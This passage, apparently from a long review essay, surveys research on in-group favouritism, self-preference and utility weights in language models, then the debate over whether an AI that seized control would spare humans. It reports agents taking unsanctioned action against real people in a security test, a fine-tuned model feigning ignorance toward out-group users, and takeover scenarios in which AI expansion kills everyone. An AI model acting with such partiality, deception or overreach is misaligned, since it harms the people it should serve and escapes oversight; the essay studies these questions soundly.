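Tajfel's experiment is famous, so a model's training data may include many descriptions of it, and the model may simply reproduce the known result. The model also has nothing to gain or lose in the task, because it keeps none of the points.

### Labels and shared history

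*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) addressed both problems with 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. In a typical run, eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then gave each agent separate decisions, some with the group labels hidden and some without a record of the earlier rounds.

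Favouritism, F, is the number of points an agent gives to its own group minus the number it gives to the other, so a split of 8 to 2 scores 6. Two differences separate the effect of the label from the effect of experience:

label effect = F(label, no history) − F(no label, no history)

history effect = F(label and history) − F(label, no history)

Messi Lee's *Toward a social psychology of AI* (2026), which Chen cites, reported human-like favouritism in a single allocation where the models gave up nothing. Twelve of Chen's 18 models also showed a large label effect under those conditions. When Chen let the agents keep any points they did not give away, the effect fell in all twelve, from a median of about 6 points to about 2. The table shows six of the 18 models, and its last two columns give favouritism after Chen replaced the real history with a scripted one.

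| Model | Label effect, giving is free | Label effect, giving is costly | History effect, giving is costly | F after seeing each group favour itself | F after seeing own group favour the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 | 5.97 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 8.96 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 5.61 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 | 7.21 | −5.44 |
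| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 5.74 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.83 | −3.23 |

Some of the history effect is a change in generosity. Agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model, while agents with a history kept less than 3 in most models. An agent that gives three points to its own group and keeps the other seven scores 3, while one that gives all ten to its own group scores 10, even though both are equally partial.

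The scripted histories are better evidence because they changed which group the agents favoured. When the history showed an agent's own group favouring the other group, all 18 models favoured the other group too. When it showed everyone splitting the points evenly, no model's favouritism exceeded 1.6. A model reproducing the textbook result would have favoured its own group whatever the history showed. Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do, and use the group label to extend that behaviour to strangers.

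This also explains GPT-6 Astra's apparent fairness. It opened almost every game with an even split, so the history it observed was also even, but it strongly favoured its own group when the script showed groups doing the same. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, copying its group's generosity to outsiders but hardly copying favouritism, so a reluctance to favour their own side may limit how far some models conform.

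An individual's record could override the group's. In another script, each group favoured its own members, but one member of the agent's group had always been stingy towards the agent and one outsider had always been generous to it. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the stingy insider.

Chen also had some members of an agent's own group turn against it for five rounds while the rest went along. Afterwards, most models stopped giving points even to members who had taken no active part. Favouritism towards the group recovered most when the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the offenders. In GPT-5.6 Terra, it was later 2.3 if nobody did anything, 6.1 after the offenders apologised, 6.9 after they returned the points and 9.3 after the reprimand. This fits the conformity account, because a reprimand shows what the group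 approves of. Contrary to one prediction, however, when a member won a prize and shared it, the agents were no more generous to the rest of that member's group, perhaps because a single act does not establish a norm.

The exact numbers depend on how the prompt is worded. In GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the history effect, and only the nine stronger models showed a sizeable effect under all four wordings. But if conformity is the main cause, the same model could be fair in one deployment and biased in another. For example, a refund agent that joined a team of agents that doubted every supplier's invoices might start doubting them too, without further training.

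### Partiality that totals conceal

Small differences in treatment can accumulate. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, simulated 20 agents over 500 turns, using six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On each turn, one agent met another at random and chose an action, such as complimenting, criticising or cooperating with it, or staying neutral. Fixed rules turned these actions into trust scores between 0 and 1. When the prompts did not show the group labels, "Kappa" and "Tilon", trust was about equal within and between groups. When they did, agents on all six models came to trust their own group more than the other, by 0.014 to 0.100.

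The Llama model complimented its own group roughly 91% of the time and the other group 79%, a gap of 11.9 percentage points. An auditor who only counted actions could easily have missed this, because about 85% of the model's actions were compliments and showing the group labels changed no action's overall share by more than 0.6 points. When Llama did not compliment outsiders, it mostly stayed neutral, and none of the six models became more critical or gossiped more. Similarly, a developer who checked only how many refunds a model approved would not notice if it approved more for one group.

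The accumulated trust partly reflects the rules of the simulation. Each prompt included the agent's current trust scores, so an agent might treat another coolly in turn 400 because of their past dealings as well as the group label. Lee therefore uses the difference in actions as the main measure. Making cooperation scarce did not increase the bias in any model, although theories of human conflict suggest that competition for resources should increase hostility.

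### The group of the character a model plays

When a prompt gives a model a character, the model may favour people who resemble that character. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, gave agents detailed descriptions of fictional Americans and created two peers for each, one with a similar description and one with a dissimilar one. An agent first answered a question alone. It then saw two different wrong answers, one from each peer, and could change its own. Counting only questions that the agent had originally got right, the researchers define a *tribe coefficient*:

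TC = P(agent adopts the similar peer's wrong answer) − P(agent adopts the dissimilar peer's wrong answer).

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B were more persuaded by peers similar to themselves, and the effect grew as the difference in similarity between the two peers increased. Similar peers were more persuasive even when both peers gave the same wrong answer in separate trials, so the quality of the answers cannot explain the effect. In another test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from dissimilar peers.

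Removing the descriptions brought the coefficient close to zero. The partiality therefore came from the character, and the model may have been portraying that character accurately. A retired farmer from Iowa, for example, might well trust another farmer over a stockbroker. At the highest similarity setting, the peer was almost the same character as the agent, so agreeing with it could also have been a way of staying consistent. The wrong answers would still do harm in a system that uses such characters to make decisions. Lei and colleagues tried three remedies, and the most effective was instructing the agents to ignore identity and judge each argument on its logic.

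Assigning a model a character can affect whether it takes part in an experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b sometimes refused to allocate points by group. Without an assigned character, it refused 10–24% of the time, depending on the version of the task, compared with at most 4.4% when the prompt made it either very agreeable or very disagreeable. Experiments that discard refusals could therefore overstate how strongly the model favours one group over another when it has no assigned character.

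### A model's own name and family

Models also tend to rate their own writing above that of other models. They may do this out of self-preference, because the writing is better, or because they prefer a familiar style. To avoid the last two explanations, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested names instead of writing. They gave a model a list of good and bad words, such as "peace" and "war", and asked it to write one of two names after each. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 put their own name after the good words and a rival's after the bad ones for 87–98% of the list.

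The preference vanished when the researchers reached GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, where nothing in the prompt told it which model it was. It then favoured its own name only 51–53% of the time, about as often as chance. This allowed the researchers to assign it an identity:

| What the prompt told GPT-4o | Share of words on which it favoured GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|
| Nothing about its identity | 52.7% |
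| It was ChatGPT | 94.3% |
| It was Gemini | 0.2% |

The preference evidently depended on the identity given in the prompt rather than on who had actually developed the model. Telling GPT-4o "You are not ChatGPT" did not make it favour ChatGPT, so mentioning the name was not enough to produce the preference. Similar preferences appeared when the models evaluated job candidates and proposals for AI technology.

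Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not just playing a role, because Gemini 2.0 Flash was just as biased when they instructed it to be neutral. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who promise to be neutral often remain biased, and a model portraying someone with a given identity could do the same. A single sentence can also reverse the preference, which makes it hard to tell whether the model is just playing a character that likes itself.

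A preference for a name could also become a preference for other models that share it. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five open model families had to elect a leader or agree on whom to exclude. The agents succeeded or failed together, so none gained by supporting its own family. The researchers recorded which agents came to agree, then scored how well the resulting clusters matched the model families, with 0 meaning chance and 1 a perfect match.

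Without labels, the match between clusters and model families was at most 0.08. When every agent could see the others' families, it was 0.24–0.53 in the elections and 0.55–0.76 in the exclusion game. The researchers then shuffled the labels, for example by telling a Qwen model that it was Gemma. The clusters followed the false labels much more closely than the true families, and the agents also formed clusters when the labels were only colours. On average, true family labels made groups use 55% more tokens and lowered their success rate from 96% to 81%.

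Familiarity of style cannot explain this preference. Messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable to it, but the difference was small, appeared even without labels, and depended on the true family when the labels were false. The preference also does not look like kin selection among copies, because sharing parameters made little difference unless the agents also shared a label.

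The agents may have used the labels to coordinate rather than out of partiality. A group choosing one leader from 25 agents it barely knows needs some way to limit the options, and "let's all back a Gemma" is an obvious proposal. The messages contained more talk of coordination when the labels were shuffled. If the agents were using the labels this way, the labels worked poorly, since they made agreement harder. A developer can avoid the problem by hiding model names from the agents while keeping them in the system's records.

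### Other AI systems and humans

People are more likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes from their own group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether this is also true of language models, using 12 open models and nine sets of questions. Each model saw seven peers give the same wrong answer. When the peers had no group labels, the models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time. The table shows how group labels changed this rate.

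| Groups named in the prompt | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| The model's own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI systems and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |

The models followed AI peers more often than unlabelled ones but did not significantly discount humans, perhaps because they have learned to defer to people or assumed that the unlabelled peers were human. They may have followed AI peers more often because they consider AI systems better at such questions, not out of loyalty. Competence can't explain the results for Blue and Green, which were at least as strong overall. The family comparison is harder to interpret, because the other family was always GPT and models may have specific beliefs about it.

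Adding one peer who gave the correct answer did not reliably help. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the correct peer from the other group, the models adopted the wrong answer 21.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% when there was no such peer. Reasoning before answering helped more, halving conformity to unlabelled peers to 6.7% and removing most of the effect of group labels. The problem may be smaller in systems that reason at length, though agents also often exchange quick messages.

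A model might also favour AI systems without seeing any labels. Laurito and colleagues reported in *AI–AI bias* (2025) that language models prefer communications written by language models to those written by humans. This could disadvantage people if a model chose between an application written by a person and one written by an AI. But models may prefer AI-written text because it is more familiar or matches what their training rewarded, rather than because they favour AI systems. To separate these explanations, researchers could have people and models write in the same style, then vary whom the prompt names as the author.

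To test more directly whether agents favour AI systems over humans, Wang and colleagues told the agents that the other group consisted entirely of humans. Favouritism disappeared in all three versions of the payoff table, and the agents chose columns near the middle. The favouritism returned when the agents were unsure whether the other party was really human. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have absorbed a habit of favouring their own side from human text, and have separately absorbed a norm of treating humans well, which applies only when they recognise a human.

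This is good for people identified to a model as human, but less so for anyone who reaches it through an automated form or another agent. Mentioning humans might also improve a model's behaviour because it could suggest that someone is watching. The experiments on o3 showed that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes its grader rewards, and fairness towards humans might depend on such beliefs too. An experimenter could test this by separately varying whether the recipient is human and whether a human will see the decision. If agents were fair to humans only when someone would see the decision, their fairness would depend more on being observed than on the recipient being human.

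### Where partiality comes from

Human text is an obvious source of in-group preference in language models. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 language models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Many of the models showed both *in-group solidarity*, a tendency to write positively about "us", and *out-group hostility*, a tendency to write negatively about "them". These models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how common the biases are today, but the paper's experiments on training data are still informative.

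Iyer (2024) reports in *New Research Finds Large Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Bias* that fine-tuning models on partisan text made out-group hostility about five times as strong, whereas training on human feedback reduced it. Devitt reports in *AI Mirrors Human Bias* that filtering polarising text out of the training data reduced both in-group solidarity and out-group hostility. Savcisens (2025), commenting on the study in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, considers biased training text the likely cause of the models' group bias.

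These results fit imitation well. People usually write "we are" about groups they like, so a model trained to predict text can continue the sentence warmly without having an in-group of its own. Filtering the training data changes whose writing the model imitates. Because a sentence completion may only imitate human writing, it is weak evidence of how the model would act as an agent. The allocation experiments test this more directly, but Chen's results suggest that an agent's recent input can matter more than anything about groups in its training data.

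In-group preference can also develop without human text. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* describes reinforcement learning agents that started with no knowledge and learned only from images and rewards. They became biased between groups that differed only in colour, because they had more experience with one group and learned to associate its appearance with reward. Enough good experiences with the other group overcame the bias, but it took longer to overcome than to acquire. Filtering text would not prevent this kind of bias. For example, if an AI agent that handles refunds were trained with helpful teammates who all had the same label, it might learn to trust the label itself. Developers could reduce that risk by varying the agent's teammates.

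### Training a model to favour people who share its tastes

If partiality generalises as misalignment does, training a model to favour one trivial group might make it favour other groups too. Researchers tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on preferences about fruit. In each example, a prompt gave the model a favourite fruit, such as limes, and the user either shared that preference or opposed it.

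The first experiment trained *selective agreement*, in which the model agrees with the opinions of users who share its taste in fruit and disagrees with those of users who don't. The training opinions concerned politics and research on language processing. The researchers then tested the model on philosophical questions, with favourite film genres in place of fruit. A version trained on equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing examples did not differ significantly from the original model. When the training examples were mostly disagreeing, agreement fell with both groups, from 83.5% to 69.0% with users who shared the model's taste in films and from 72.0% to 67.0% with those who didn't.

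The second experiment trained the model in *selective helpfulness*, which meant answering general-knowledge questions for users who shared its taste or expressed none, and refusing or hedging for users whose tastes conflicted with its own. This behaviour carried over weakly to politics. When the prompt described the model as a strong supporter of the Democrats and the user as a Republican, the model claimed not to know the smallest prime number that ends in 5, although the answer, 5, was one of the options. The effect did not appear when the prompt only hinted at the user's politics.

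The evidence is thin. The test of selective agreement used only 100 questions for each kind of user, repeated with three random seeds. It changed both the subject and the type of preference, so it can't show which change prevented the transfer. The researchers tested only one model and judged the transfer to politics mainly by reading examples. The political prompts explicitly named the two sides, so the model may have learned a rule for prompts that contain a stated conflict rather than a dislike of outsiders.

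The persona account of emergent misalignment suggests another reason the training had so little effect. Hardly anyone in human text withholds answers from people who dislike limes, so the training data did not match a familiar character. Political partisans are much more common. A better test of whether partiality spreads would be to train a model to withhold help from its political opponents, then test it on religion, nationality and fruit.

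## Whose interests models count, and how much

Researchers estimate how much weight a model gives the interests of different parties by having it choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times, then calculating how much of one outcome it treats as equal to another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of study on five models and found that the weights depend on what the model is writing. When the choice was part of a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in a video script, and for none in a news article, a Reddit post or a bare question.

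### From choices to exchange rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, developed the method at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. They show a model two outcomes, such as saving a child from a terminal illness and receiving a kayak, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and accept only "A" or "B" as an answer. They put each question ten times in each order, which gives a probability instead of a single choice. They then assume that the utility of each outcome varies around a mean μ with variance σ², so that the probability of preferring x to y is

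P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>)/√(σ²<sub>x</sub> + σ²<sub>y</sub>)),

where Φ turns any number into a probability using the normal distribution. If utilities fitted to some of the choices also predict the rest, the model's preferences are coherent. For GPT-4o they predicted 92.0% of held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for a program that answers at random.

To compare lives in different countries, the researchers vary the number of people saved, N, and fit a curve for each country X:

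U<sub>X</sub>(N) = a<sub>X</sub> ln N + b<sub>X</sub>.

The exchange rate between lives in two countries is the ratio of the numbers of people at which the model's two utility curves have the same height. Suppose the utility of saving N people is 0.5 ln N + 1.0 for an invented country, Northland, and 0.5 ln N + 0.2 for another, Southland. Saving ten Northlanders then has a utility of 2.15. Southland's curve reaches 2.15 when ln N is 3.90, or about 50 people, so the exchange rate is about five Southlanders to one Northlander.

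This figure depends on the slope as well as on which country the model prefers. If every outcome has a variance of 0.32, the model saves one Northlander over one Southlander 84% of the time. With a slope of 0.25 instead of 0.5, it would make the same one-to-one choices, but the exchange rate would be about 25 to 1. A model whose choices depend little on the number of people saved can therefore seem to put a tiny value on some people's lives.

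Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued about ten lives in the United States as much as one in Japan. Of the 11 countries compared, it valued lives in Nigeria most and lives in the United States least. The researchers also compared years of healthy life for particular individuals, and GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. "Other AI agent" came tenth of 13, ahead of only three public figures, so GPT-4o did not favour AI systems over people in general.

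An exchange rate also combines wᵢ and uᵢ, which are separate in the notation G + Σwᵢuᵢ. A model might give everyone the same weight wᵢ but assign some people a higher uᵢ because it estimates that they gain more from being saved. Life expectancy can't explain why GPT-4o ranked lives in Nigeria above lives in Japan, since people live much longer in Japan. But the model could have been responding to poverty, or to how often charities write about saving lives in each country.

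The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but its questions about countries concern trust and influence rather than lives, such as which of two countries the model would rather see gain influence. A model could distrust a government and still count its citizens' lives equally. A gap of 400 points between two countries' scores means the model picks the higher-ranked one about ten times as often as the other, so the scores are not exchange rates either.

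### Wording, order and the option not to choose

In the original study, Mazeika and colleagues tested the effect of wording and context by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, renaming the options and placing the questions after long passages of software engineering work. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions.

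A different kind of rewording had a much larger effect. One reader reran the experiment with the published code but made each option state both that one group would be saved and that the other would die. The groups stayed in the same order, but most of the difference between them disappeared. GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4.

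Mazeika replied that the questions deliberately ask how good a piece of news is compared with an assumed baseline, so spelling out the other group's deaths describes a different state of the world. He added that exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before answering. His reply makes sense of the discrepancy, but it also weakens the most alarming reading of the results, because preferring one piece of news to another doesn't show that a model would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person.

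In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to forcing models to choose. In a case study, they found that the main results of *Utility Engineering* did not hold when a model could say it was indifferent. They also gave five models questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the answer's text, often changed the responses by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

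Models often favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first, but it chose consistently when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and across many models this made the fitted utilities predict choices better. This is a good answer to the complaint about order, but a weaker one to Khan and colleagues, because a model with a slight leaning may still prefer not to choose between two people's lives, and a forced choice records only the leaning.

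### How the task changes the weights

Trhlik and colleagues asked models the same question in the context of different tasks. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing between two outcomes from a set of 50, which included averted deaths, money, saved animals and events affecting the AI itself. The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, because every model ranked saving lives above receiving money and receiving money above debt. But within that broad order, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

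The first two columns of numbers below give the rank correlation between the two contexts that agreed least. The last column shows how much the ratio between two outcomes' utilities typically changed between the contexts where it was smallest and largest.

| Model | Human lives | Animals | Change in utility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.85 | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.59 | 0.97 | 2.15× |
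| Qwen3 30B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 3.68× |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its human-life outcomes in almost the same order in every context. This is weaker evidence of stable concern than it appears, because the outcomes for each region include both preventing a death and adding one year to a life, and a model that always ranks preventing deaths first will score well on consistency. Trhlik and colleagues calculate their ratios by dividing one utility by another, with "no change" fixed at zero, whereas Mazeika and colleagues compare the numbers of people at which utilities are equal, so a doubling of Trhlik and colleagues' ratio does not mean that the model would trade twice as many lives.

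Random variation doesn't explain the effect of context. In a related experiment, Llama 3.3 70B chose which of two countries had better "vibes", a more interesting culture or a higher life expectancy. Changing the writing task significantly altered its choices in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the question and 5% for changing the randomness of sampling. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences change or whether it infers that readers of a Reddit post expect different answers than readers of an essay do, but the result is the same for anyone affected by the model's decisions.

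### Animals

Outcomes in which 100 animals of one species, such as cats, dogs, bees or elephants, are saved had the least stable ranks of any group in the study. Between two contexts, they moved an average of 3.1 places among the 50 outcomes, and 34% of these changes were significant (58% in Qwen3 30B). World events such as nuclear war moved an average of 1.4 places, and 7% of those changes were significant. Relative to money, the value of animal outcomes varied less than that of human lives. The ratio of an outcome's utility to that of $1 million typically varied across contexts by a factor of 1.58 for animals and 1.84 for human lives.

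Models rank species quite consistently when the wording of the question stays the same. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models. These utilities predicted 93.7% of held-out choices between saving different animals, about the same as for choices between saving people of different nationalities. Mazeika and colleagues had also compared animals with AI systems, and the biases they found include favouring AIs over animals.

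These choices show which animals a model would save, but not whether it gives weight to the animals' own interests. A model may save elephants over bees because elephants are endangered or popular, or because it estimates that they suffer more. An experimenter could isolate concern for suffering by keeping the species and number the same and varying only how much pain the animals would experience. Questions about rescue also leave out advice, the most common way a chatbot affects animals. When a farmer asks for the cheapest way to house hens, the model isn't choosing between lives, and it can leave the hens' welfare out of its answer without ranking them below anything else.

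### Training a model to count others differently

Developers can directly change how much weight a model gives to different interests by training it on choices. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to represent the public. For each question, a larger Llama model played six Americans with profiles drawn from census data, and each of them voted. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes. The smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell.

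The effect is large, but the test was close to the training data. About 10,200 training questions covered only 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared in roughly 55 comparisons. Most of the held-out questions paired familiar outcomes in new ways. The model's open-ended answers also matched its highest-ranked outcome slightly less often, 30.0% of the time compared with 36.6% before.

A simulated assembly does not necessarily broaden the range of interests a model takes into account. Foreigners and animals have no vote in a simulated American assembly, so their interests count only as far as the voters care about them. A developer who wanted everyone's interests to count equally would have to specify equal weights or choose different voters.

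Training on compassionate text is another possibility. EmpatheticDialogues, a 2018 dataset, contains about 25,000 conversations covering 32 emotions, and models fine-tuned on it received better empathy ratings from both people and automatic measures. Those ratings cover how a reply treats the person in the conversation, not how much weight a model gives to people or animals outside it. The experiments on warmth also showed that a model can learn to sound caring while giving a user worse information.

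Documents about AI systems that consider outsiders' interests would be closer to the aim. The effect might not last, since Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI systems lost most of their benefit when OpenAI followed them with reinforcement learning. A trial with documents about hens or distant strangers would therefore need to measure how much weight the model gives to their interests before training on the documents, after it, and again after reinforcement learning.

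### Stated concern and conduct

A model might rank lives consistently when asked and still not act on the ranking. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by having models write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving a number of people of a given religion or nationality. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked high and one for an outcome it had ranked low. Three other models judged the two entries without knowing the prize.

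The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, not significantly more than chance. The models could have done better, because adding a plea for effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. They also responded to some consequences. When the prize would fund something clearly harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no prize attached.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices are not evidence of goals that motivate it elsewhere. That seems right for effort on writing tasks, but the result also has a more favourable interpretation. In three of the four sets of outcomes, both prizes saved lives, and a decent person would work equally hard to save either group. A model might still divide scarce medicine unequally, since it would then have to choose between the groups instead of working for one at a time.

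Agents with internet access can do much more harm than a model writing an essay. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents that had access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. That conduct alone does not show whether the agents recognised the harm they could do.

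To find out, an experimenter could replay such a scenario, tell the model in some runs that its target is a real, unrelated person, and ask it separately whether the action would be harmful. If the model said yes but acted against the person just as often as in the other runs, teaching it more about right and wrong would not obviously help, because it would already recognise the harm and act anyway. The model might also have disbelieved that the person was real. That would make its conduct less callous but hardly safer, because a model that can dismiss true warnings as part of a test may harm real people.

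If a newer model acted against the target less often, it might have more concern for the target, or it might only be quicker to suspect a test. The experimenter could compare only the runs in which neither model mentions a test, but these could still include runs in which a model suspected a test without saying so.

### Whether a model should be impartial

Not everyone agrees that equal weights are the right goal. In 1793 the philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire in which a rescuer could save either the archbishop Fénelon, whose books would benefit thousands, or his chambermaid. Godwin thought the rescuer should save the archbishop, even if the maid were the rescuer's own mother. Most people find this repellent, and many ethical theories permit or require us to do more for our children, friends and patients than for strangers. Bernard Williams, a twentieth-century critic of impartial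 theories, argued that a man has "one thought too many" if he stops to ask whether morality allows him to save his wife before others.

An AI assistant has no family, but it has users who share confidential information with it and rely on its advice, much as they rely on a lawyer or doctor. A lawyer would do her job badly if she gave the other side's interests the same weight as her client's. Even someone who starts from impartial concern can accept such roles, because people may do better overall when each has an adviser on their side.

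Unlike in-group preference, this kind of partiality depends on the model's role. A model with a duty to its user would transfer its loyalty when a new user arrived, and it would expect the other party's assistant to be loyal to its own user. The role also limits what the model may do for its user. A lawyer may argue only her client's case, but she may not forge evidence against the opponent. Similarly, a model handling refunds may put more effort into a customer's claim than a supplier's, but it may not invent a fault in the supplier's invoice.

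A model's duty to its user is no reason to value strangers' lives differently by nationality. Other roles sometimes justify unequal treatment, as when a national health service uses a model to allocate care and instructs it to put residents first. An exchange rate between lives, measured when the model has no assigned role, does not show how the model would act in such a job or whether it would return to equal treatment afterwards.

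Even strict impartiality does not require valuing every creature's life equally. Philosophers who extend equal consideration to animals usually mean that equal pains count equally, whoever feels them. A person can lose plans and relationships that a bee doesn't have, so saving the person may matter far more, without any bias against bees. A developer who trained a model to value every life equally would be taking a side in a dispute about what each life contains. That dispute is partly factual, and training data cannot resolve it.

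## The argument over whether AI systems would be even slightly kind

An AI system powerful enough to take control of the world might let people live in peace even if its concern for them were very small and far from impartial. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, measures this concern by the share of its resources the system would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. He thinks even a trillionth of its resources might be enough to give everyone now alive a long and happy life.

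Christiano raised the question in reply to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of very capable AI. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares argued that wanting a universe full of diverse, flourishing beings is itself a human value, which an AI wouldn't acquire just by being intelligent. Christiano accepted this but objected to the further suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their atoms. By kindness he meant giving some weight to the preferences of whatever weak agents exist, which doesn't require a shared taste in art or humour, or any particular hopes for the universe.

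Both men think an AI takeover would be a disaster. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. An AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on humanity would still keep the rest for itself.

### What a tiny share would buy

MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with no wish to keep people alive wouldn't give up even this small amount of energy for them. Christiano argues that an AI probably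 would have at least a faint wish to keep people alive.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how much AI systems would give up by sparing humans. If AI systems expanded their industry as fast as possible, they would probably kill everyone as a by-product, perhaps by boiling the oceans. Sparing people would delay the expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. He thinks the AI systems would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Scanning people's brains and keeping only digital copies might take about a trillionth.

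However, an AI that cares slightly about people won't necessarily devote a small share of its resources to them. Suppose an AI has resources R, and keeping people alive takes a share c. If it values resources at ln R, giving up that share lowers its utility by −ln(1 − c), which is about c for small c, however large R is. If it values every unit of resources equally, the loss is cR, which grows with R. Suppose an AI of this second kind can reach a billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, and would give up a million stars to save humanity. If saving humanity takes a billionth of its resources, it would have to give up an entire galaxy, so it would let everyone die.

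Christiano's measure excludes this case by definition, because an AI counts as kind only if it actually gives up the share. He sometimes pictures a mind as many motives that bargain with each other. A kind motive with a billionth of the bargaining power would then control about a billionth of the resources, however large the total is.

### Four arguments that kindness is unnatural

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares argues against the hope that an AI would become kind simply because its training rewarded it for getting on with others. His first premise is that other traits could bring the same benefits as kindness. Kindness helped our ancestors win trust and form alliances, and so have more children. But a reputation for honesty can also win trust, as can a mind that others find easy to read, and an AI might acquire one of these traits instead of kindness.

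This shows that kindness isn't necessary, but kindness could still be common. Our ancestors could build reputations too, and they became kind anyway. Sociopaths remain a minority, perhaps because people are fairly good at spotting those who only pretend to care.

The second premise is that human kindness depends on many details. People differ in how far they adopt another person's aims, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. Soares expects a very different mind to differ in these details too, so that we wouldn't recognise the result as kind. For example, power corrupts people in familiar ways, but an unfamiliar kind of power might corrupt an AI before anyone knew to guard against it.

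How much this lowers the odds depends on how the causes of kindness combine. Suppose there are ten, and each has an independent 30% chance of having a counterpart in AI training. The probability of kindness is then about six in a million if it requires all ten causes, but 97% if any one of them can produce a little kindness. Yudkowsky listed about ten causes of human kindness, such as trading favours and using empathy to understand others. Christiano replied that they seem to add up rather than depend on each other, so he thinks the second case is closer to the truth. A long list would then make it less likely that humans are a rare exception. But the causes may not be independent. If most of them require growing up among equals, for instance, an AI could lack nearly all of them.

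Soares's third premise concerns empathy. He finds it plausible that people understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, so that imagining someone else's pain is itself painful. An AI might instead model people with parts of its network that have no connection to its own motives. This worry applies more to a system built from scratch than to a language model, which uses the same network to portray both the Assistant and the user. When Marks and colleagues had Claude complete a user's message about a coin toss, the Assistant's preferences affected the result, so the model evidently didn't fully separate the two characters. This isn't evidence of empathy, because a model that confuses its own wishes with the user's might just as easily assume that the user wants whatever it wants. Soares also offers empathy as only one example of how a mind with a different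 design could respond differently to the same incentives.

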